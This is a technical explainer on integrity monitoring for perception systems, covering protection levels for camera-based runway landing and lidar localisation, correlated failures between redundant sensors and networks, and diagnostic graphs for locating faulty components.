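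A second constellation can expose a wide fault because different organisations run the two systems. Engineers treat simultaneous wide faults in two constellations as unlikely enough to ignore. They base the other probabilities on service records, continuous ground monitoring and commitments published by the constellation's operator. According to the chapter, the commitments are essential because the records alone are too short to demonstrate such low fault rates.

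### Runway corners in place of satellites

A runway seen through a camera offers similar redundancy because surveyors have measured where its corners are. Researchers at Stanford and A³, an Airbus innovation centre, applied RAIM to this case. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built the fault detector in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, and Beyer Bruvik and colleagues then added the protection level.

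In the 2025 system, a neural network locates the four corners of the runway in an image. For each corner, it produces a heat map of likely positions and takes their weighted average, which can be more precise than a single pixel. It also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate. During training, the network receives a large penalty if it makes a big error but states a small uncertainty, and a smaller penalty if it states more uncertainty than needed. The researchers trained it on 10,093 runway images from a public dataset and tested it on 1,261 others. The version used for fault detection had an average error of 0.8 pixels.

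Four corners with two image coordinates each give eight measurements. The aircraft's pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. A solver finds the pose that best fits the measurements, then calculates where the known corners should appear in the image from that pose. The residuals are the differences between these calculated positions and the network's output, and the chi-square test has 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom.

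On the test images, the statistic closely followed the theoretical distribution, although the network was slightly overconfident. The researchers suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. They then simulated a mistake the network had made on one image, placing the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft pose fits two correct near corners and two far corners misplaced by that much, so the residuals became large. The statistics for these altered cases were clearly separate from those for the normal cases.

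The test can catch errors even when the network is confident. But Valentin and colleagues note that it gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. For example, if the network found the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, all four would fit a valid pose relative to the wrong runway, and the pose estimate would include the full error.

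### How large the runway bounds are

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels in a simulation of a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long. They placed the camera 1 kilometre before the runway at a height of 150 metres and added noise of 1 pixel to each coordinate. The permitted integrity risk was 1 in 100,000, fifty times the LPV-200 figure. They also assumed that each keypoint (a runway corner or another known point) has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the others, but no one has measured this rate for the network.

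With four corners, even an error of 1 pixel gave a protection level along the runway of more than 400 metres, over ten times the horizontal alert limit for LPV-200. With 20 keypoints along the runway's edges, the bound fell to about 32 metres, and with 30 it was below 26. The researchers show that with many keypoints, the contribution of noise shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/2), where *n* is now the number of keypoints, and the contribution of undetected faults in proportion to *n*^(−3/4).

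Distance along the runway is hard to measure because the camera faces it almost head-on. Moving the aircraft forwards shifts the corners in the image in nearly the same way as tilting its nose. If another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation, the solver has only three unknowns and this ambiguity disappears. At 2 kilometres, supplying the orientation reduced the bound along the runway from over 700 metres to under 140. The sideways and vertical bounds fell about tenfold, from between 24 and 52 metres to about 2.5 and 6 metres. These smaller bounds assume the supplied orientation is exact, so they don't account for faults in the instrument that provides it.

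The bound's reliability depends heavily on the assumed fault rate. The calculation reserves half of the total permitted risk, or 5 in a million, for faults. The probability of a fault among the four corners is about 4 in 10,000, so the test can miss about 1.25% of single-corner faults and stay within that allowance. If the real rate were 1 in 100 per corner, the same threshold and bound could allow a risk of 5 in 10,000, fifty times the total permitted risk.

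The assumption that corners fail independently matters even more. Detecting a fault in a set of corners requires enough fault-free measurements from the other corners to determine the pose. With two corners at fault, the other two supply four measurements for six unknowns, so some two-corner errors leave no residual. The four-corner bound therefore covers only one faulty corner at a time. If corners fail independently, a particular pair fails together once in 100 million images, which is rare enough to leave out of the bound.

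But the mistake that Valentin and colleagues reproduced, a misplaced far end, moves two corners together. If a network made this mistake in one image in 10,000, its probability alone would be ten times the total permitted risk. The test caught the 184-metre version, but the four-corner bound doesn't cover smaller shifts of the same kind. With at least five keypoints, the calculation can include pairs of faults, but the bound is larger.

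Any error in the network's uncertainty estimates also carries over to the protection level. If the network estimates half the real noise, the bound is half as large as it should be. The residuals would then tend to look too large and cause more alarms, which gives some warning, but the test is weak because it has only two degrees of freedom. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues therefore say that operational use would require a measured limit on the fault rate and a check of the uncertainty estimates. They have not yet tested the bounds on real runway images.

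### Bounds for camera and lidar localisation

Robots and cars also use cameras and lidar to find their position, often by matching what they see to a map. Unlike in satellite navigation, a single mistake spoils several measurements. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) points out that each image feature provides two or three measurements, depending on the cameras, so a method that allows for only one faulty measurement can't cover even one faulty feature.

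The matching can also go wrong when repeated features make it unclear which point in one image corresponds to which in another, a problem described in *A Particle Filtering Framework for Integrity Risk of GNSS-Camera Sensor Fusion* (Mohanty, Gupta and Gao, 2021). A row of identical windows, for example, could shift many matches by one window, producing errors that agree with one another. The paper's system compares the likely positions based on camera data with those based on satellite data, and gives less weight to measurements that don't fit.

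*IM-GIV* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates protection levels for a combination of satellites, motion sensors and a camera. It assumes fault probabilities of 1 in 100,000 for a satellite, 1 in 1,000 for the motion sensors and 1 in 10,000 for visual measurements. It also assumes that faults are independent, which makes the probability of simultaneous satellite and camera faults about one in a billion. It therefore gives this combination no share of the risk budget. The independence assumption needs evidence in a city, where the same tall buildings can reflect satellite signals and confuse the camera with repeated windows.

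Absorbed faults can also occur with lidar. In a long, featureless corridor, a scan looks almost the same from one metre further along, so it does little to stop the estimated position from drifting along the corridor. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*. Their method assumes that every lidar error lies within a fixed range and calculates all the positions compatible with those ranges, without using fault probabilities. On public datasets, the resulting region always contained the true position. In one of those datasets, bounds from methods based on Gaussian noise contained it on average between 0% and 85% of the time, depending on the method.

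In one corridor recording, however, the region never contained the true position until the researchers added a step that detects poorly determined directions and relies on the motion sensors in those directions. The bounds are also fairly wide, averaging about 1.8 metres in length indoors, while typical position errors were 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The guarantee holds only if the assumed range of lidar errors is right, so the method replaces an assumption about how often faults occur with one about how large errors can get.

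A test in which every error stays within its bound is only limited evidence that the bound fails as rarely as claimed. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts advanced RAIM to cars in streets between tall buildings, using satellites and motion sensors. In two drives, every error stayed within its valid bound, though one reached 96% of it. Successive errors were strongly correlated, so thousands of readings amounted to far fewer independent tests, and the paper describes the result as a consistency check rather than a validation of the risk figure. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), on locating vehicles in tunnels, likewise calls such a bound only a candidate protection level until tests establish how often it fails.

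Some systems are called integrity monitors even though they don't calculate an error bound. Claxton, Malone and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates*, trained a small network to accept or reject the positions a robot estimates by matching camera images to a stored route. In one experiment, which also combined recent accepted matches with wheel measurements, the share of positions within tolerance rose from about 97% to 99%. This is useful for a slow robot, but one wrong position in a hundred is far more than is acceptable in aviation, and the robot has no estimate of how wrong an accepted position could be.

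### Detected objects and missed objects

Protection levels are easiest to apply to the position of an object that several channels have already detected. The 50-centimetre limit for pedestrians would become the alert limit, and the car would rely on a reported position only while its protection level was below 50 centimetres. But the geometry of other road users, unlike that of a runway, has not been surveyed. If the monitor also has to estimate the length, width and height of an unfamiliar vehicle, each adds an unknown and leaves less redundancy for detecting faults.

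Object detectors also lack the fault statistics that satellite operators collect. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, developers would need about 30,000 independent labelled cases with no faults. Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene, so they don't count as independent. The result would apply only to the conditions sampled, and retraining the network could change the rate.

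Satellite engineers also use known fault rates to make testing feasible. Blanch and colleagues calculate that directly testing a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour would take more than 300 million simulated hours. By making faults about 800 times as common in the simulation and adjusting the pass mark to match, they reduce this to about 380,000 hours. If the real fault rates are unknown, nobody can convert the result back into a risk on the road.

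Correlated failures are another obstacle because fog or an unfamiliar object can affect several channels or many image points at once. Engineers could add a fault hypothesis for each shared cause, as advanced RAIM does for the failure of a whole constellation. This gives a finite error bound only if the shared cause leaves enough measurements unaffected.

These equations don't cover missed objects. RAIM bounds the error in a continuous quantity, such as a distance, and *z* = *Hx* + *v* + *f* requires a measurement of that quantity. If the detector never reports a pedestrian, there is no estimate to bound. The protection levels of all the reported objects could be below 50 centimetres even if the detector has missed the most important object.

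The definition of integrity risk is easier to transfer than the calculation. In the stopped-car scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, fourteen consecutive misses lead to a crash. A run of misses that leaves too little time to brake would be equivalent to exceeding the alert limit, and the integrity risk would be the probability of such a run without a timely alarm. Estimating it would require data on how long misses last and how often the monitor detects them. The monitor would also need evidence from outside the object list, such as the unmatched lidar echoes that Buerkle and colleagues use.

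## What agreement between redundant channels proves

Protection levels depend on fault rates, which developers rarely have for object detectors. Comparing two channels can give an error bound without such rates, provided that at least one channel is accurate. Suppose the true distance to a pedestrian is *x*, the camera channel reports *a* and the lidar channel reports *b*. If the reports differ by at most *d* and the lidar is within *e* of the truth, then

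|*a* − *x*| ≤ |*a* − *b*| + |*b* − *x*| ≤ *d* + *e*

For example, if the lidar is accurate to 10 centimetres and the reports differ by 30, the camera's error is at most 40 centimetres, which is within Borg and colleagues' limit of 50. If the camera is the accurate one, the same bound applies to the lidar, so engineers need to know only that one of the channels is accurate, not which one. Without that knowledge, both channels could be wrong by any amount even when their reports are identical.

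### The median and Marzullo's intervals

With three channels, a monitor can bound the error even when one of them is very wrong. If at most one channel errs by more than *e*, the median report is within *e* of the truth, because at least two reports are that accurate and the median is either one of them or lies between them. The same argument works for two wrong channels out of five, or *f* out of 2*f* + 1.

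In 1990 the computer scientist Keith Marzullo published a more general form for sensors with different accuracies. Each channel reports an interval that contains the true value if the channel is working. If at most *f* of *n* channels are wrong, the true value must lie in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals. The fused interval runs from the smallest value that lies in at least *n* − *f* intervals to the largest.

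With a tolerance of 0.5 metres, the earlier distance readings of 40.1, 39.8 and 43.0 metres give intervals of 39.6–40.6, 39.3–40.3 and 42.5–43.5 metres. The result depends on how many wrong channels the engineer allows for.

| Wrong channels allowed | Intervals that must contain the truth | Fused interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | No such point exists |
| One | At least two | 39.6 to 40.3 m |
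| Two | At least one | 39.3 to 43.5 m |

If fewer than half the channels are wrong, the fused interval is never wider than the widest interval reported. Its left end lies in at least *n* − *f* intervals, and so does its right end. These two counts add up to more than *n*, so at least one interval contains both ends. If fewer than a third of the channels are wrong, at least one of the intervals containing both ends comes from a working channel. That guarantee fails with three channels and one fault, and a faulty radar reporting a very wide interval would widen the result from 0.7 metres to 1.3.

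Comparing the channels can refute the engineer's assumption about how many are wrong, as the first row does for "none", but cannot confirm it. If the third channel is correct and the other two share an error, the median is wrong by 2.9 metres.

Even counting the independent channels can be difficult. *Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time* (Ratasich, Platzer and colleagues, 2019) describes a monitor built for a rover that must stop before it hits an obstacle. The monitor can estimate the distance to the nearest one in five ways, using sensors that include a lidar, a sonar and a depth camera. But a lidar error corrupts three of the five estimates, because some of the apparently separate signals are calculated from lidar data. A median of five tolerates only two wrong estimates, so one faulty lidar would be enough to make it wrong.

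Ratasich and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in time, because sensors deliver readings at different rates and with different delays. If an object approaches at 15 metres per second and its timestamp may be off by 0.05 seconds, the interval must extend another 0.75 metres on each side. The monitor needs this extra width to avoid false alarms about fast objects, but it can then no longer support a limit of 50 centimetres.

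### How correlation changes the failure rate

All these bounds assume that only so many channels fail together. How likely that is depends on the correlation between their failures. Suppose the camera and lidar channels each miss an object with probability *p*. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. From its definition,

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

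The table shows the result for *p* = 0.001.

| Correlation | Objects missed by both, per million | Probability that the lidar misses an object the camera has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 251 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 60% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from one in a million to about one in 10,000. A single shared cause that makes both channels miss once in 10,000 cases would be enough to produce this increase. Correlation also reduces the benefit of better detectors. If each channel's miss rate falls tenfold, the joint rate falls a hundredfold under independence but only about tenfold when the correlation stays at 0.1.

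The channels' misses can be correlated even if no event directly disables both channels. Suppose each channel misses one object in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in fog, a tenth of all objects appear in fog, and the misses are independent within each condition. Each channel then misses about one object in 900 overall. Multiplying these averages gives 1.2 joint misses per million objects, but the actual rate is about 10 per million because both channels miss mostly in fog.

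Software that combines reports from several observers often assumes that their errors are independent. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026) describe connected vehicles that divide a traffic scene into cells and share their observations of which cells are occupied. Their method uses Bayes' rule to combine the reports as independent evidence. If each vehicle is right 90% of the time and the starting probability of an obstacle in a cell is 50%, three reports that the cell is free reduce that probability to about 0.14%. If the vehicles all ran the same network and made exactly the same errors, three reports would provide no more evidence than one, and the probability would still be 10%.

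In a simulated roundabout, sharing data among six vehicles raised the proportion of occupied cells they found from 82% to 94%. Much of the benefit of such systems comes from one vehicle seeing places that are hidden from another, and this doesn't require their errors to be independent. Antonopoulos and colleagues also check whether vehicles contradict one another about cells that several of them can see, but a shared error passes this check.

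### Programs and networks that make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced the same question with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports new experiments now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985; journal version 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test cases. Each program was extremely reliable, but several programs failed on the same case substantially more often than independence predicted, because programmers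 can find the same cases difficult even when they work separately.

Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson reply in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only whether failures were statistically independent. Three versions may still be more reliable than one, but engineers cannot calculate the gain by multiplying failure rates. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

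Neural networks can also fail together because they learned from the same examples. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured this with pairs of small image classifiers, using one dataset of handwritten letters and another of small colour photographs of animals and machines. The researchers varied whether the two networks had the same training images, architecture and method of setting initial weights, and they repeated every combination ten times.

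When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 on letters and about 0.74 on photographs. Training them on separate images reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.66. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident, and it was close to 1 in the eighth of images with the highest confidence, so high confidence from both networks did not rule out a shared error.

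Gottschalk and colleagues then trained networks to avoid each other's mistakes. A strong penalty pushed the correlation on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A milder penalty left the correlation near 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Voting among five ordinary networks helped little. At least three of the five were right on 92% of the letters, about the same as a single network. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 96%. On a dataset of three-dimensional digits, the researchers gave each of five networks a view from a different angle, as a simple imitation of different sensors. The correlation fell to about 0.24, and at least three networks were right about 82% of the time, compared with a predicted 90%.

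These correlations may not carry over to cars. The networks were simple and made errors on roughly 10% to 30% of images, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings do not apply directly to cameras, lidars and radars, which differ from one another more than two views of a digit do. Still, the experiment refutes the general claim that separately trained networks fail independently.

### Estimating error rates from disagreement

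A test fleet can record how often its channels disagree without anyone labelling the data. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) examines whether engineers can use these records to estimate each sensor's reliability, with a method based on Bayesian inference. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* explains that this method would let developers learn from fleet data without the slow work of establishing the true state of the road.

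A simplified version shows why this is possible. Suppose the camera, lidar and radar each answer whether a certain area contains an object, and their errors are rare and independent. Two channels then disagree about as often as the sum of their error rates. If the camera and lidar disagree in 3% of cases, the camera and radar in 4%, and the lidar and radar in 5%, there are three equations:

camera + lidar = 3%, camera + radar = 4%, lidar + radar = 5%

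The only solution is an error rate of 1% for the camera, 2% for the lidar and 3% for the radar. Finding these rates does not require knowing whether an object was there.

Now suppose that all three channels also make the same error in another 5% of cases. Their real error rates are 6%, 7% and 8%, but they disagree as often as before, so the equations still give 1%, 2% and 3%. If instead only the camera and lidar share an extra error, in 1% of cases, their real rates are 2% and 3%, and the radar's is still 3%. The equations then give 1%, 2% and 4%. The radar appears to be the worst channel because it does not share the others' error.

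With two channels, assuming independence can greatly underestimate how many objects both miss. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1, the camera and the lidar each miss 1,000 of a million objects, including 101 that both miss. The engineer can count only the objects that at least one channel reports: 998,101 from both, 899 from the camera alone and 899 from the lidar alone. Under independence, the estimated number that both missed is 899 × 899 / 998,101, or about 0.8, which is less than a hundredth of the actual 101.

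Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. For three channels that can produce both misses and phantoms, there are seven unknowns: how often an object is present, three miss rates and three phantom rates. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. That is just enough if three conditions hold:

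- Once the true state is given, one channel's error doesn't make another's more likely.
- The channels are right more often than wrong. Otherwise, reversing every answer would explain the data equally well.
- The error rates stay the same across the pooled data. Mixing clear and foggy drives creates a correlation even if the errors are independent in each.

Every correlation adds an unknown. Four channels supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six to spare. But four channels also form six pairs, and each pair may have one correlation when an object is present and another when the area is empty, so there are 12 possible correlations to estimate. A Bayesian method can still give an answer if the engineer supplies a prior, a statement of which correlations are plausible. Where the data can't distinguish between two correlations, the answer will still depend on that prior.

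The software also has to match reports of the same object before it can count disagreements. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023) proposes a complete pipeline for field tests. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest labelling a moderate subset of the data to measure how closely disagreements between networks correspond to real errors. However, a subset large enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 may be far too small to rule out one of 0.01.

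### Faults that affect several sensors

Engineers can also look for dependence by asking what could make several sensors fail together. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort camera, lidar and radar faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, combinations such as a cracked lens with condensation in the crack. They consider it reasonable to assume independence under isolated environmental conditions. For example, direct sunlight can blind a camera while the radar keeps measuring distance. But they also list rain, snow and dirt on protective covers as problems for all three sensors, though radar copes better with bad weather.

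Calibration faults are errors in the settings that relate a sensor's data to the vehicle. They can develop gradually through vibration and ageing, or suddenly after a knock or a repair. Possenti and colleagues note that each sensor still appears healthy. If a camera turns by one degree, the reported position of a car 60 metres ahead moves about 1 metre sideways. Comparing the camera's result with the lidar's can expose this error, even though both detectors are working correctly. But if both sensors sit on the same roof rack and the rack turns, both positions move by the same metre and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

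The taxonomy classes timing faults as software faults because they come from delays or wrong timestamps in the sensor's software. Possenti and colleagues also provide a toolkit that adds faults to recorded drives, including camera and lidar delays of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. With these delays, a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second would appear 0.5 to 4 metres behind the true position. If only the camera is late, the two sensors give conflicting positions, but if both are late by the same amount, they agree on where the cyclist used to be. Comparing the sensors in a parked car facing a wall would reveal neither fault, because nothing moves during the delay.

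The toolkit has 94 fault routines, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars. It processes each sensor's data separately, so testers have to schedule matching faults in several streams to study a shared cause. Its severity levels are not calibrated against measurements of damaged sensors. Tests with the toolkit can therefore show whether a monitor detects a given fault, but they cannot provide the correlation needed to calculate the joint failure rate.

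Possenti and colleagues recommend comparing different types of sensor for calibration faults, and checking timestamps and the order of frames for software faults. The timestamp check can detect a delay that both channels share, provided it uses a clock the fault has not affected. Diagnostic graphs address the separate problem of working out which component caused a disagreement.

### Mobileye's separate systems and the case against multiplying

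Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has based a safety argument on this kind of redundancy. In the design it calls True Redundancy, one system perceives the road using only cameras and another using only radar and lidar. Each is meant to support safe driving without the other.

Using two redundant systems could reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose each system has a dangerous perception failure in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Confirming that rate directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million hours without a joint failure. Confirming the two separate rates would take about 37,000 failure-free hours for each system.

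Keeping the systems separate makes physical sense because darkness or glare affects a camera much more than a radar. It also makes it possible to compare their outputs. If one network combined all the sensor data at the start, there would be no separate outputs, and Gottschalk and colleagues note that developers could test such a system only as a whole.

The saving shrinks quickly if failures are correlated. With a correlation of 0.01, the two systems would fail together about once in a million hours, and with 0.1, about once in 100,000 hours. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled frames are needed to show that perception causes far fewer deaths than human drivers do. Even on their most favourable assumptions, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion. Two independent subsystems reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 37 billion.

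Developers could try to prove that the correlation is small enough, but this takes about as much data as the direct test. To rely on a joint rate of one in 100 million hours, they would have to show that the correlation is at most about one in 10,000. The uncertainty of a correlation estimated from *N* independent hours is roughly 1/√*N*, so they would again need hundreds of millions of hours. Gottschalk and colleagues derive this result for the ideal case in which the true correlation is zero.

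Two channels also reduce only one kind of error at a time. If the car responds to any object that either channel reports, it misses only the objects that both miss, but it also responds to every phantom, an object that isn't there, that either reports. If it responds only when both channels agree, it rejects most phantoms but misses every object that either channel misses. With three independent channels, a majority vote can reduce both kinds of error, because two channels must fail for the result to be wrong.

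In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) analysed such a vote and concluded that road tests could demonstrate the reliability of a system with several sensors if their errors were only weakly dependent. This is compatible with the calculations of Gottschalk and colleagues, who also find that very low correlations greatly reduce the testing required. Whether cameras, radars and lidars on real roads meet that condition is still an open question. The different physics of the sensors makes a low correlation plausible, but it is not evidence that the correlation is as low as one in 10,000, particularly when the sensors share a clock, a mounting or the same bad weather.

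## Diagnostic graphs for locating a faulty component

When two channels disagree, engineers and accident investigators need to know which component caused the disagreement, because a broken camera and a broken fusion program require different responses. Fault detection establishes that something has failed, and fault identification establishes what. A diagnostic graph helps with identification by linking each possible failure to the tests relevant to it, so a program can work backwards from the pattern of passes and fails to a likely cause.

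### Computers that test one another

The idea comes from the 1960s, when engineers expected computers to consist of many units that could test one another. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966 report, 1967 journal paper), Preparata, Metze and Chien asked how to find the faulty units when the units testing them may also be faulty. In their model, a healthy unit always reports correctly whether the unit it tests is faulty, while a faulty unit may report either result. They called the full list of test results the syndrome.

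In one example, five units form a ring and each tests the next. If only unit 1 is faulty, unit 5 reports the fault, units 2, 3 and 4 report that their neighbours are healthy, and unit 1 may report anything about unit 2. If units 1 and 2 are both faulty, unit 5 still reports unit 1, and unit 2 may still report that unit 3 is healthy, so the syndrome can be the same. The ring can therefore identify any single fault but not every pair. With up to two faults, it can always locate at least one. That is enough for a technician, who can replace that unit and test again, but a moving car has to identify all its faulty units at once.

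Preparata and colleagues proved that identifying up to *t* simultaneous faults in one step requires at least 2*t* + 1 units, with at least *t* others testing each one. With only 2*t* units, half could be faulty, and each half could pass its own members and fail all the others, so the syndrome would not reveal which half was faulty. If fewer than *t* units test a unit, all of its testers could be faulty, which leaves no reliable information about it. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that these conditions are also sufficient when no two units test each other, and they found necessary and sufficient conditions for the general case.

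### Modules, failure modes and tests

The parts of a perception system do different jobs, run at different rates and can produce wrong outputs without breaking. At MIT, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone adapted the multiprocessor model to such systems in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020). *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) then developed a more general framework, which this section mainly follows.

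The framework divides a perception system into modules, such as a camera-based detector, and outputs, such as the list of objects it produces. Each module and each output has one or more failure modes. For example, the camera detector might receive an image unlike anything in its training data, and its list might then lack an object. At any moment a failure mode is either active or inactive, so a list of zeros and ones, *f*, describes the state of the whole system. The monitor treats the modules as black boxes and has to infer *f* from their outputs alone.

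Each diagnostic test passes or fails, and its scope is the set of failure modes it gives information about. A test that compares the camera's object list with the lidar's has failures of both lists in its scope. Other tests examine a single output, such as a test that fails if a lidar-based motion estimate implies a movement the vehicle could not have made. The graph connects each test to the failure modes in its scope. It also includes relations that engineers know in advance, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong.

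To reason backwards from a result, the monitor needs a model of how tests behave. Antonante and colleagues define four.

| Test model | No failure in scope | Some failures active, but not all | All failures in scope active |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | pass | fail | fail |
| Weak-OR | pass | fail | pass or fail |
| Weaker-OR | pass | pass or fail | pass or fail |
| Noisy-OR | usually pass | usually fail | even more likely to fail |

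(The paper's printed formula for Weak-OR appears to swap pass and fail, but its explanation matches the table.)

A test that compares two detectors passes if both miss the same pedestrian, so it can't be an OR test, which must fail whenever any component it checks is faulty. A weak-OR test may pass in this case. Weaker-OR is the easiest to achieve in practice, since it requires only that a test pass when nothing is wrong.

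Noisy-OR replaces these rules with probabilities. If *dᵢ* is the probability that the test detects failure *i*, and *aᵢ* the probability of a false alarm when that failure is inactive, then

P(pass | *f*) = Π (1 − *dᵢ*) × Π (1 − *aᵢ*)

where the first product runs over the active failures in the scope and the second over the inactive ones. Take a comparison of two detectors with *d* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.02. The test fails with a probability of about 4% if both detectors are right, 90% if one is wrong and 99% if both are wrong. The last figure is a poor description of a shared miss, which makes the comparison more likely to pass. The framework also permits other probability models, and one of these could represent shared misses if developers had the data to estimate how often they occur.

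### Three detectors compared in pairs

A triangle of three detectors is the smallest arrangement that can identify a fault by comparison. Suppose there is a pedestrian ahead. A camera, a lidar and a radar each report whether there is one, and the three comparisons follow the Weak-OR model.

| Detectors that miss the pedestrian | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
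| Camera | fail | fail | pass |
| Lidar | fail | pass | fail |
| Radar | pass | fail | fail |
| Camera and lidar | pass or fail | fail | fail |
| All three | pass or fail | pass or fail | pass or fail |

If at most one detector is wrong, each syndrome has only one explanation. But if the camera and lidar miss the same pedestrian, they agree with each other and both disagree with the radar, which is the same syndrome a faulty radar produces. A monitor that assumes a single fault would then diagnose the radar as faulty, even though it is the only detector that found the pedestrian. A car that ignored the radar as a result would be less safe than one with no diagnosis.

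The monitor identifies the wrong detector as faulty more often when failures are correlated. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1, the camera and lidar shared 101 misses per million objects. If the radar alone misses roughly 1,000 per million, the monitor would identify a healthy radar as faulty about once in eleven times this syndrome appeared, compared with about once in a thousand if the failures were independent.

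Identifying any two faults takes at least five detectors. With four, two could report the pedestrian while the other two agreed that the road was clear, and the comparisons alone would not show which pair was right.

### The conditions for diagnosability

The diagnosability of a graph is the largest number *κ* for which the syndrome always identifies the active failures correctly, as long as there are no more than *κ* of them. Equivalently, no two different sets of up to *κ* failures can ever produce the same syndrome. For Weak-OR tests that each compare two failure modes, Antonante and colleagues use the theorem of Hakimi and Amin. A graph with *N* failure modes has a diagnosability of at least *κ* if it meets three conditions:

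- *κ* is at most (*N* − 1)/2.
- Each failure mode is in the scope of at least *κ* tests.
- For every whole number *q* from 0 to *κ* − 1, any group of *N* − 2*κ* + *q* failure modes shares tests with more than *q* failure modes outside the group.

The triangle meets all three conditions for *κ* = 1. The third condition excludes graphs that have plenty of tests but too few connections between different parts. Antonante and colleagues give an example from 2020, a system of 11 modules that locates a car using satellite navigation, lidar, cameras, motion sensors and a map. Each module is tested by at least two others, so the first two conditions allow a diagnosability of 2. But one group of eight modules tests only one module outside the group, and the third condition requires at least two. The system can therefore guarantee to identify only one fault.

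Engineers can calculate all this before a car goes on the road and add sensors or tests where the graph is weak. But the result depends on the test model. With Weaker-OR tests, even a single fault may leave every test passing, so diagnosability is zero no matter how many tests there are.

### Adding time to the graph

A temporal diagnostic graph stacks copies of the graph from successive moments and adds tests between them. These tests check, for example, that an object still in view doesn't vanish and that the car's estimated position doesn't jump. Antonante and colleagues prove that the stacked graph is at least as diagnosable as the least diagnosable of its copies. In the 2020 example, three modules that run 100 times a second have a diagnosability of 1 at any single moment, which rises to 3 over three successive moments with added tests between them.

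The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the stacked graph counts a module once for each moment. A module that is wrong at all three moments uses up all three permitted faults, and two such modules count as six. The guarantee therefore still covers only one persistent fault, though the extra moments make it possible to identify some combinations of brief faults. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) separates these cases by whether a component's condition can change during the observations. Assuming a fixed condition suits circuits, whose parts last far longer than the observation period, while allowing it to change suits intermittent faults.

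In a revised version of the 2020 paper with the same title, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021) tested brief faults by corrupting a simulated car's satellite positions for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. Their monitor detected every fault. It never identified the faulty modules with a single graph, but did so in 46% of cases with two stacked graphs. The corrupted position also made the fused position estimate wrong, so the graph contained two faults, but identification was guaranteed only when there was one.

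### From a syndrome to a diagnosis

The simplest way to interpret a syndrome is to find the smallest set of failures that explains it. For Weaker-OR tests, this means choosing as few active failures as possible while including at least one from the scope of every failed test. If the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, a camera failure alone explains both disagreements. The general problem is computationally hard, but Antonante and colleagues solved theirs in about 3 milliseconds.

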